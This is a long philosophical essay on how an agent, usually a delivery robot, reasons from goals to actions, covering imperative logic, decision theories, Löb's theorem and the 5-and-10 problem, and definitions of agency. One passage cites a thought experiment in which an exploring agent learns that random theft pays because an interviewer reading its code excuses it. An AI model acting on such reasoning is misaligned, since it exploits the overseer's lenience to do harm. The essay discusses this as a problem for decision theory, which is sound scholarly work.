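In *Compliance and Command III*, Kit Fine imagines giving a robot information in statements and instructions in imperatives, and looks for a form of language from which the robot could work out what to do. On Fine's theory, the content of an imperative is given by the actions that exactly comply with it or contravene it. One imperative contains another if it amounts to the other plus something further, so "post the letter and lock the office" contains "post the letter". But "post the letter" does not contain "post the letter or burn it", because burning the letter plays no part in complying with "post the letter". In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin credits the system with an elegant solution to Ross's puzzle but offers counterexamples to its treatment of instructions joined by "and".

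Conditional instructions, such as "take an umbrella if it rains", can't be interpreted using single actions alone. Fine interprets them with plans, which assign an action to each of a number of situations. If the language is expressive enough, any instruction can be rewritten as a choice among such plans. But Fine has to give up the rule that logically equivalent sentences can always replace each other. "It is raining" is logically equivalent to "it is raining, or it is raining with a strong wind", and in Fine's system "if A or B, do X" amounts to "if A, do X, and if B, do X". With the replacement rule, "take an umbrella if it rains" would therefore imply "take an umbrella if it rains with a strong wind", which is bad advice.

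In the building that a crowd visits on some days, a robot that could detect the crowd would always arrive if it followed the plan "if there is a crowd, take the long corridor; if not, take the short one". It would not have to predict anything, because the plan's condition concerns what the robot finds in front of it and the rest is an instruction. The robot could follow the plan without knowing where each corridor leads, although whoever wrote the plan needed to know this.

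On the linguist Paul Portner's account of imperatives, the agent has to do more of this work. An assertion adds something to what speaker and listener jointly take for granted, while an imperative adds an item to the listener's to-do list. The list ranks possible futures: one is better than another if the agent does everything on the list that it does in the other, plus at least one more item. With "deliver the parcel" on its list, the robot knows that futures with a delivered parcel are better, but not which corridor leads to them. Fine's rewriting would not identify the corridor either if "deliver the parcel" were one of the basic actions. To choose a corridor, the robot has to combine the instruction with a conditional.

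### From the goal to the corridor

Suppose the dispatcher has radioed that both corridors are clear. The robot might reason as follows:

1. Get the parcel there.
2. If I take the long corridor, it will get there.
3. So take the long corridor.

Line 2 correctly answers an interventional question, but the argument is not deductively valid. The robot could comply with line 1 by taking the short corridor, and line 2 would still be true. Without the commands, the argument affirms the consequent, like concluding that Abi pressed the button because the machine stopped.

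The argument would pass the compliance test if line 2 read "it will get there only if I take the long corridor", as on days when a crowd fills the short one. Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, call such an action a necessary means. Their main example, from the philosopher G. H. von Wright, is someone who wants a hut to be habitable, which it won't be unless they heat it. A sufficient means is an action that will achieve the end, and a weakly sufficient means is one that may do so, like pulling the trigger of a starting pistol that sometimes misfires. Hughes and colleagues add that the agent must be able to perform the action. Without that condition, walking down a locked corridor would count as a sufficient means to any end, because in their logic every outcome trivially follows from an impossible action.

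People rely on sufficient means all the time, because most goals can be reached in several ways. In 1966 the philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed judging such reasoning by a different standard. According to *A logic and semantics for imperatives*, an instruction is "satisfactory" in Kenny's sense if obeying it will satisfy the wishes that the speaker means to express. Good practical reasoning should never lead from a satisfactory instruction to an unsatisfactory one. If getting the parcel there is all the dispatcher wants, and taking the long corridor gets it there, then "take the long corridor" is satisfactory too. The inference runs backwards along the conditional, from the goal to something that suffices for it. As a result, the two standards give opposite verdicts on many examples:

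| Inference | Does it preserve compliance? | Does it preserve sufficiency for the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel; the long corridor will get it there; so take the long corridor | No | Yes |
| Deliver the parcel; it will get there only if you unlock the door; so unlock the door | Yes | No |
| Post the letter; so post it or burn it | Yes | No |
| Post the letter; so post it and smash the window | No | Yes |

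Kenny's standard blocks Ross's inference, since an agent that posts or burns the letter may not have posted it. The last row shows a problem with the standard, which accepts posting the letter and smashing the window because the letter does get posted. That plan is bad because people also want to keep their windows. The standard therefore rules out such plans only if the list of goals is complete. A robot whose only goal is delivery would have no reason to prefer going round a trolley to ramming it.

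This also explains how a new goal can overturn a conclusion. Suppose cleaners have just waxed the long corridor and the dispatcher adds "keep off the wet floor". Lines 1 and 2 still hold, but the robot should no longer conclude that it should take the long corridor, because that route no longer satisfies everything the dispatcher wants. A valid deduction can't fail this way, since adding premises never makes it invalid. Even a necessary means can be ruled out, as in a case Hansen takes from Philippa Foot, where someone is under orders to support their aged parents but can do so only by robbing somebody. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) compares adopting a plan to adopting an explanation: a plan should achieve at least some of the agent's important ends and conflict with as few of the others as possible.

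Kenny's standard does not always pick out one action. Before the waxing, both corridors were satisfactory, though the robot could take only one. On an ordinary morning, when the robot knows only that its chances are 0.6 and 0.8, neither corridor guarantees arrival, so neither is satisfactory. Expected utility handles that case because it ranks options that might fail. In *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, Aune thinks that practical reasoning needs no special logical principles. One could give the robot the premises "I will take whichever corridor has the higher expected utility" and "the long corridor has the higher expected utility". The conclusion "I will take the long corridor" then follows by ordinary logic. But the first premise must commit the robot to acting as well as forecast its behaviour, so the second direction of fit is still present, now in a premise.

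The link between ends and means is also the subject of Immanuel Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative requires an action as a means to some end that one has or might have, while a categorical imperative applies whatever one's ends are. Kant held that anyone who wills an end also wills, so far as they are rational, the indispensable means that are in their power. This principle directs the robot to the long corridor when a crowd fills the short one, but is silent when either would do. "Hypothetical" here means that the requirement depends on an end. It does not mean that the agent has to suppose anything. Many philosophers now read the principle as leaving a choice between taking the means and giving up the end, so the person who refuses to rob anyone need not be irrational. (Whether a machine could give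 up an end for reasons of its own depends on where its ends come from.)

### Signals that describe and direct at once

Millikan argues that simple agents don't need what the robot has needed so far, which is a goal, a conditional and some way of combining them. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call describes, since it works properly only if there is food there, and it also directs, since its function is to bring the chicks to the food. Presumably the call leads straight to the action, without the chick first forming the belief that there is food over there, consulting its desire to eat and inferring that it should go. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She thinks the honeybee's dance is another, because it indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly.

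Millikan thinks that signals that both describe a situation and direct a response are more basic than separate descriptions and commands, not a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so both require the ability to draw practical inferences. If she is right, beliefs and desires evolved after these dual-purpose signals.

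We can build a delivery robot on this model by putting a beacon in each corridor that sounds a tone when the corridor is clear, and wiring the robot to drive towards the tone. The tone both describes the corridor as clear and directs the robot into it. The robot adjusts its route from day to day without a separate goal or a conditional about what would happen if it went the other way.

If the robot must instead meet a visitor who is somewhere in the crowd, it needs to know that the crowd is in the short corridor. A robot that stores this fact separately from its goals can use it both to keep parcels out of that corridor and to go there to find the visitor. The robot with the beacons goes the wrong way. Its tone carries information about the crowd, but the robot can use it only to drive towards a clear corridor, so somebody would have to build in a new response. For ten facts and ten goals,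 a robot that stores them separately needs twenty entries and some means of combining them, while one with a separate link for every pairing needs up to a hundred links. Millikan mentions that simple agents of this kind also cannot store facts for which they have no immediate use, or hold goals that they do not yet know how to pursue.

The line between the two designs may not be sharp. Danón, in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, separates "pure" pushmi-pullyu representations from more complex ones that allow an animal to respond more flexibly. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that adding Millikan's claim about simple signals to the core of her theory of content makes all representations pushmi-pullyu, which would undermine much of the reason for introducing the category. The errand with the visitor still separates the two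 robots, because it tests what each can do with the information it has, however its signals are classified.

Sophisticated agents still use representations that both describe and direct, and Millikan suggests that human intentions are among them. Someone who intends to go to the market on Friday has a representation that guides them there, and can also treat it as a fact about Friday when deciding what else to do that day. This saves the brain from storing the same thing twice. A robot could likewise use "I will take the long corridor" both to steer its wheels and to predict that it will pass the charging point. Reconsidering would then be difficult, because the robot would have to work out what would happen if it took the short corridor while its own records describe it as taking the long one.

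## How can an agent reason about an action it will not take?

Suppose the robot at the fork knows its own program well enough to work out, before comparing the corridors, that it will take the long one. It can still work out what would happen in the short one, but it already knows it will not go that way. Every agent that chooses is in a milder version of this position, because it compares several actions and performs only one. Philosophers of action have asked whether people can sensibly deliberate if they think only one of their options is possible. Researchers who study programs with access to their own code have asked how such a program can evaluate an option it can prove it will reject.

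### Must a deliberator believe that its options are open?

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes a hiker who stops at a fork in a path. He tells a companion that he can take either branch, depending on which he chooses, that he doesn't yet know which it will be, and that he is unaware of anything that will cause him to take one or the other. Most people would say the same, but philosophers disagree about what this commits him to. Richard Taylor held that the hiker could not regard the choice as up to him if he thought conditions outside his control had already fixed it. If so, people who believe in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, contradict themselves whenever they deliberate. Peter van Inwagen reached a similar conclusion about anyone who rejects free will.

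Van Inwagen supports this with the case of someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. This person can deliberate about which handle to try first, but apparently not about which door to leave by. Determinists seem to be in that position all the time, since they believe that only one option is open and don't know which.

The usual reply is that deliberation requires only that agents be uncertain what they will do and have some confidence that deliberating makes a difference. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) adopts two conditions from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Under the openness condition, agents must not be certain which of the actions they are considering they will perform, and must not believe that any of them conflicts with what they are treating as settled. Under the efficacy condition, they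 must believe that if deliberation led them to judge an action best, they would, under normal conditions, perform it for that reason. The person in the room fails the efficacy condition, because judging the left door best won't get them through it if it is locked. A determinist can meet it, because even if the past has fixed both the hiker's judgement and his route, he can still believe that he would take the other branch if he judged it better.

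Kapitan shows why efficacy is not enough without openness. In one example, Nadia believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but also that her dislike of the taste and fear of a rash will keep her from choosing it. Chocolate is therefore no longer an open option for her. Other versions of the reply emphasize efficacy. Dana Nelkin requires deliberators to see their deliberation as explaining why they do one thing rather than another. Daniel Dennett describes a deterministic robot that has a real opportunity whenever the outcome of its deliberation will be a decisive factor in what happens.

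Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* offers a counterexample to all of these accounts. Betty can press the left button and receive $1,000, or press the right one and send the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide whether to make her briefly a little more selfish, so that she presses left, or a little less selfish, so that she presses right. She doesn't know which they will do. They will not interfere with her judgement about what she has most reason to do. Cohen argues that Betty meets every proposed condition yet can't rationally deliberate about which button to press. He then argues that the same would be true if the neuroscientists had programmed her at birth, or if her upbringing or ordinary natural causes had fixed her choice.

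Caruso accepts that the cases are alike but concludes that Betty can deliberate, because people can deliberate when natural causes fix their choices. Cohen had compared her to Alex, who is watching billiards on television and can't deliberate about which ball to let the player pocket. Caruso points out that Alex plays no part in the shot, whereas Betty presses the button as a result of her own decision.

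That difference is real, but it does not show that Betty's deliberation has any point. In Cohen's case, she presses left if the neuroscientists make her more selfish, whichever button she judges best. She meets the efficacy condition only because it concerns normal conditions, and she believes hers are not normal. A simpler condition would require that deliberators not believe they will act the same way whatever they conclude. This would rule out Betty but not the ordinary determinist. A robot would be in Betty's position if its comparison of the corridors had no effect on its motors, and its engineers might as well remove the comparison.

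Some philosophers think that even these conditions demand too much belief. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, describes a man who decides to go to work by Oxford Street rather than Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether either street is open, but assumes that both are. On this view, deliberators need only lack the belief that any of their options is unavailable. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that people who deny ever having real alternatives still fail this weaker test. Neil Levy, in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, rejects van Inwagen's claim that people cannot deliberate about an act unless they believe they can perform it.

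The robot therefore doesn't need an opinion about determinism. It may still need to be ignorant of what it will do, which is easy for a hiker but may not be for a program that can read its own code. One of Chevarie-Cossette's examples suggests that even this ignorance is unnecessary. A chess novice whose teacher has told him to castle knows that he will, but wants to see why it is a good move before he decides to make it. He can still compare castling with the alternatives. For a program, though, knowing what it will do can make it compare its options incorrectly.

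### A proof that the ten is worth nothing

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can happen in an easy choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It is a program that knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out the value of the bill it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

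One would expect it to take the ten. But let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0", and consider what would follow if there were a proof of P:

1. The agent would find the proof and, since 5 is more than 0, would take the five.
2. It would get 5, so the first half of P would be true.
3. It would not take the ten, so the second half of P would be true too, because the "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false.
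4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

The four steps show only that a proof of P would make P true. But by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any standard formal system strong enough for arithmetic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent can work through the four steps itself, so if it searches for long enough, it proves P and takes the five.

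If a system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, then by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose that S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and by combining the two it can prove P. Since P is true if it is provable, P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P is true, which is exactly S. We have therefore proved S, so S is provable, and P follows.

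The agent makes no logical error. It can prove both "if I take the ten, I get 0" and, directly from its environment's code, "if I take the ten, I get 10". The two statements are compatible because it never takes the ten. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, sets out the proof line by line and asks whether it is valid. The proof is valid, but it depends on how the agent uses its proofs. An agent that took the five by default, and the ten whenever it found a proof favouring the ten, would take the ten.

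Demski and Garrabrant use this example to argue that we lack a good account of what it means to compare actions, even when the agent knows everything relevant and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't expect real machines to lose money this way. They also consider an agent that searches for proofs of any kind, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. That agent takes the ten here because the straightforward proof is very short. In more complicated surroundings, though, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

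Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a program that avoids the trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. Here it starts with getting 10, so it would take the five if it could prove "if I take the five, I get 10". Since taking the five gives 5, the program could prove this only by proving that it won't take the five, and it would then take the five. A consistent system can't contain such a proof, so the program goes on to consider the ten.

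This works because the program would do exactly what it had proved it would not do. However, Soares and Fallenstein's definition requires a way to know for certain whether a proof exists, which no computer has in general. It also requires outcomes that the program can prove, so it cannot help a robot choose between corridors with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8. The method can also go wrong when it evaluates another program's choices. If that program always answers "low", the method can prove that it will not answer "medium", and so may conclude that "medium" would have had the best possible result.

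### Relying on probabilities

An agent could avoid proofs and ask how things are likely to turn out given that it takes the ten. This is evidential decision theory, under which an agent should take the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It needs only conditional probabilities, not counterfactuals or a causal model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adopts it for agents that model themselves as part of their world. One reason given is that current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions.

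Evidential reasoning is good enough for the robot at the fork. Unlike the dispatcher's choices, the robot's choices are not evidence about the blockages, so conditioning on them gives the right answer.

An agent that is certain what it will do can't use conditional probability to evaluate the alternatives. The probability of getting 10 given that it takes the ten is the probability of both divided by the probability of taking the ten. If the agent is sure it won't take the ten, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An obvious remedy is to leave the agent a little doubt about what it will do, since no machine can be sure that its hardware will work perfectly.

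Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that this may not help. Their agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, so taking the $100 is associated with a net loss of $900. An evidential agent therefore keeps taking the $1, and its estimate remains accurate. An agent in the habit of taking the $100 would likewise correctly associate the $1 with a net loss of $999, because each habit produces the evidence that supports it.

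Forced exploration breaks the circle by making the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If rays strike one time in a million and the agent takes the $100 at random one time in a thousand, rays cause only about one in a thousand of the times it takes the $100, and the average gain is about $99. Similarly, an agent that sometimes took the $10 bill would learn that it pays $10.

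Random exploration teaches the agent what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer can't foresee a random theft and might excuse it as an anomaly, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose settled policy was to steal. Exploration also requires trying bad options, which is dangerous if one of them is stepping into a lift shaft.

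Evidential agents have another weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a letter about termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour of an infestation that would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and the owner will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house is infested and the owner will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying implies that the house is sound and refusing implies that it is infested, so an evidential agent pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house is infested. Agents that pay have infested houses just as often as agents that refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound. An evidential agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly, so this case is not answered by the defence, often given for evidential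 decision theory, that an agent with enough self-knowledge would not be misled by such correlations.

### Changing the action and leaving its causes alone

Causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 version, the agent asks how likely it is that it would get 10 if it took the ten. In Pearl's terms, the agent intervenes on its own action, and that action can have probability zero. An agent that is certain to take the five can therefore still work out that the ten would pay 10. It also takes the $100 despite the cosmic rays, and it refuses to pay the predictor because paying doesn't affect the termites.

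Causal conditionals handle every case so far if the agent has a causal model in which its action appears as a single item. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine would contain transistors, but no single thing called "the action". Treating the action as a single item is a simplification, and it matters if, for example, one choice takes so much computation that the machine overheats. The agent has to divide the world into itself and everything else, which anyone describing a decision problem from outside has already done.

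A more disputed problem arises when something in the environment predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An evidential agent values the closed box alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and both boxes at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both yields $1,000 more either way. It therefore takes both, and usually gets only $1,000 because the predictor has left the closed box empty.

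Many causal decision theorists accept this result and say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the counterfactual the agent relies on. Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the causal agent has just left with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had it taken only the closed box, the agent says it would have got nothing, but that could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

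Causal agents can also have trouble because they predict their own choices. In a story that Gibbard and Harper used, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, at a place already written in Death's book. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. The more confident he is that he will stay, the more likely he thinks it is that Damascus is written in the book, and the better fleeing looks. If he then expects to flee, staying looks better. Neither choice is stable, because his belief about what he will do changes his estimate of what he should do.

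### Supposing that an algorithm gives a different answer

Functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, treats the agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, just as 7336 is the output of adding 6288 and 1048. Two working calculators give the same sum even though neither affects the other. Likewise, a good predictor's model of the agent's decision procedure gives the same output as the agent. So when the agent considers what would follow if the procedure gave a certain output, it supposes that the prediction changes along with the action. It leaves the termites as they are, because they don't depend on the procedure.

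| Theory | What the agent varies | Newcomb's problem | Termite letter | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Nothing; it conditions on its action | Takes the closed box | Pays | A positive probability for every option |
| Causal | Its physical action | Takes both boxes | Refuses | A causal model that contains its action |
| Functional | The output of its decision procedure | Takes the closed box | Refuses | A model of what depends on the procedure |

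The three theories agree about the robot at the fork, as they do whenever an agent's action is connected to other things only through its effects. The robot has to be able to suppose that it takes a corridor, but it can use any of the three theories to do so. The differences matter in practice if two delivery robots run the same program and each has to decide whether to give way to the other. A causal robot treats the other's choice as fixed, while a functional robot expects any change in its own decision to appear in both. Evidential robots also expect their choices to match. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives this as its other reason for preferring evidential reasoning, since it allows the robots to cooperate in ways that causal reasoning rules out.

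Functional decision theory has counterintuitive results of its own. If both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, it still leaves the $1,000 behind, because a procedure that took both boxes would probably have faced an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result but regard another problem as unsolved. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to 7337. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, including "I get 0". To avoid this, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what else would change if the function's output did. They say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

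Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the impossibility often doesn't arise. "Suppose my decision procedure recommended the closed box" can mean that whatever procedure I have recommends it, which is possible because I might have had a different procedure. It can also mean that the very function I actually use gives a different output, which is impossible. People rarely know what function they use, so the possible reading is the appropriate one for them, and Kocurek thinks it is arguably enough to produce functional decision theory's verdicts. The impossible reading matters for an agent that knows its own code and is certain it would still be running that code whatever the output. Artificial agents are the most likely to be in this position.

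Some accounts of such impossible suppositions add impossible worlds to the closest-worlds theory, and others add mathematical facts to causal models. Kocurek defends an approach on which the agent reinterprets its words. To suppose that 6288 and 1048 add up to 7337, for example, it could take "add" to stand for a slightly different operation and see what else would be true on that reading. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the worry that if an agent supposes a contradiction, both a statement and its negation seem to get probability 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent's "not" has also changed its meaning within the supposition, while the "not" in the laws of probability keeps its usual meaning.

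The approach explains how an agent can suppose something impossible without concluding that everything is true. It does not yet determine which of the many possible reinterpretations the agent should use, and the agent's decision could depend on this. The agent will take both boxes if the reinterpretation changes the output of its own program but not that of the predictor's copy, and one box if it changes both. Kocurek doubts that any single ordering or graph is right for every case, and suggests that artificial agents could use standard machine-learning methods to learn which ones work best in typical situations.

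## Is hypothetical reasoning part of what it means to be an agent?

None of these decision theories applies to the robot that turns right out of habit, because that robot never evaluates an option. Some philosophers would therefore deny that it is an agent. Others would count it as one, and a few would count a thermostat too. If the strict definitions that exclude the robot are right, agents use hypothetical reasoning by definition and no experiment could find one that doesn't, so the reasons for accepting those definitions matter.

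### Definitions that require it

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) holds that the essential property of agency, in natural and artificial agents alike, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This property is meant to be "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that it accounts for the other features that agents share.

Beni and Friston (2024) give a fuller version of this idea in *Carving teleology at its joints*. They note that many things tend towards some end state, including thermostats, evolution and the weather. Their framework, the free energy principle, treats systems that persist as if they were reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. Some systems reduce it only from moment to moment. Others also estimate the mismatch that each possible action would lead to, which requires a model that extends into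 the future. On their account, only these systems, which include people but not the weather, can have goals in the sense of intended future states that may never come about.

In Pearl's terms, such a model predicts the effects of interventions, meaning what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Beni and Friston call this kind of agency "genuine" for want of a better word, and don't insist that the other kinds are fake.

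Moruzzi requires more of agents, which must be capable of counterfactual reasoning, the top rung of Pearl's ladder. Her main example is Bob, who wonders whether he would lose weight if he cycled. Moruzzi treats this question as counterfactual because Bob has never cycled and must extrapolate from how basketball affected him, but it is a question about an intervention, which he could answer by taking up cycling.

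Bob also asks whether he would have avoided gaining weight if he had eaten less on holiday in Italy. That question does belong on the top rung, because he did eat a lot, he did gain weight, and he can't take the same holiday again. (Moruzzi writes that a low probability would suggest that the food caused the weight gain, but presumably means a high one.) The answer might help Bob explain his weight gain, and Moruzzi notes that people link counterfactual reasoning to explanation and responsibility. But to decide what to eat next month, he only needs to know what will happen if he eats less. The example therefore gives a reason to require the middle rung, but not the top one, of any agent that must cope with unfamiliar options.

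A third definition comes from physics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. Their example is someone deciding whether to take the bus to campus or walk, which would mean exercise but probably rain.

To compare the two, the person needs two copies of the same picture of the morning, so that they can add the walk to one and the bus ride to the other. An ordinary computer can copy information freely, but no physical process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system, with no classical parts, cannot be an agent in their sense. They don't claim that theirs is the only concept of agency, but the result suggests that their definition marks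 a real difference. A purely quantum system couldn't deliberate about its surroundings, but it could still respond to them, because turning one input into one output requires no copies.

One objection is that a system could store the best response to every situation in a table and never compare anything. Adlam and colleagues reply that the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals, so in a complex world only a system that works out consequences as it goes could cope. That may be true, but it is a claim about what is practical, and it doesn't follow that a system with such an enormous table would fail to be an agent if somebody managed to build one.

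### Agency by degrees

Other philosophers ask how little a system needs to be an agent. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is an action only if the system learned to produce it in response to some internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold rooms, but it doesn't qualify because its makers wired that state to the heater. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, doesn't qualify either because it never learned to change colour.

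Butlin thinks Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. It would include AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, because AlexNet learned to answer "panda" to pictures of pandas. But AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture it sees next, so unlike systems that learn from rewards, it cannot do one thing in order to be able to do another.

Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch a key card, which earns nothing, before it can open the door of room 12 and deliver the parcel, which earns 1. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

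R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Let all the estimates start at zero, let γ be 0.9, and let the robot correct half of each error. The first time it happens to fetch the card and then open the door, the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.5. The estimate for fetching the card stays at zero. On the next trip, fetching the card still earns nothing, but it leads to a situation with an action worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for fetching the card rises to about 0.23.

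After enough trips, the robot fetches the card every time because doing so has led to deliveries. It cannot predict that the card will open the door. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and considers it enough, together with Dretske's conditions, for minimal agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds a higher grade of agency, in which reward learners use a model to search forward through possible actions and can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

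In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the grades with a profile on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting one's own behaviour and learning about the world), efficacy (affecting the world without others' help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lacks efficacy but scores highly on the other four.

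A system can have a minimal score on Dung's planning dimension without hypothetical reasoning. The Q-learning robot has one because it has learned that the card is worth fetching. Predicting and comparing outcomes belongs to the upper end of the goal-directedness dimension, where a system has to represent separately how valuable each outcome is and which action leads to it. A robot that can't do this may still have some score on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning. So on this account, hypothetical reasoning makes a system more of an agent, but a system can be an agent of some sort without it.

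Dung also thinks that Butlin's standard for acting for reasons is too low, because searching forward with a model is only the upper end of goal-directedness. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with many goals, and can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. A robot that simulates both corridors and picks the better one does not meet this standard unless it can also consider whether punctuality is a good reason to choose that corridor.

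### Agents that predict nothing

Many biologists would start from living things instead. Abel and colleagues divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account, which counts bacteria as agents, into four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers what happens to it according to them. None of these conditions explicitly requires prediction, and a bacterium that swims away from something harmful seems to meet all four.

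Definitions of this kind can be very broad. Adlam and colleagues report that the biologist Michael Levin counts even a traumatic memory as an agent, because it maintains itself in the brain despite the person's efforts to suppress it. A definition that covers memories may or may not be useful in biology, but it is unlikely to be much help to an engineer deciding what to build.

Dennett argues more generally that an agent needs nothing special inside it. One can try to predict a chess computer from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls the last approach the intentional stance. In his view, any system whose behavior this stance reliably predicts has beliefs and goals, whatever its machinery is like. His Skinnerian and Popperian creatures can both qualify, since the stance can also predict a well-trained creature of habit.

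Dung uses this idea for the lowest level of goal-directedness, which bacteria and chess engines reach but pocket calculators do not. Supposing that a calculator wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict its answers better. To be useful, predictions based on a system's goals have to cover situations that may never come up. If the robot's goal is to deliver the parcel to the recipient, then it would go to room 14 if the dispatcher moved the recipient there. This counterfactual can be true even if the robot has never considered the possibility.

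### Goals that a system never reaches

Mid-twentieth-century philosophers hoped to define goals using observed behaviour alone. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out their two main conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise stop it. A falcon and a heat-seeking missile both meet these conditions, because each can pursue a target from different starting positions and change direction when the target does.

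But systems can have goals that they never reach. A badly tuned missile may overshoot its target every time. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. Its behaviour so far fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. The natural solution is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. Likewise, suppose a broken lift has kept a robot from reaching room 12 all week. The robot still has the goal of delivering there if it would do so once somebody repaired the lift.

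Definitions of goal-directedness use counterfactuals to state facts about the system. A glass would break if someone dropped it, and this is true without the glass considering being dropped. Similarly, "the cat would chase a mouse" describes the cat's dispositions but leaves open whether the cat is imagining mice. If agents are defined as systems of which certain counterfactuals are true, an extra premise is needed to conclude that they reason counterfactually.

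The definitions are also hard to get right. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it wasn't crouching there to get cream. A bird of prey may keep missing because its quarry casts confusing shadows. Adding "unless something gets in the way" makes the definition trivial if an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, because the definition is then true whether or not the cat would catch the mouse.

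Tugby points out that philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to define fragility by what would happen if the object were struck. Tugby does not rule out a successful definition, but explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of the system and that the counterfactuals are symptoms of it. Another response is that a goal is an internal representation, which would settle what the cat wants even if nothing ever comes out of the hole. But it is hard to see how very simple systems could have such a representation, and even if they did, it would not by itself let them work out what an action would lead to.

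### Changing what an action does

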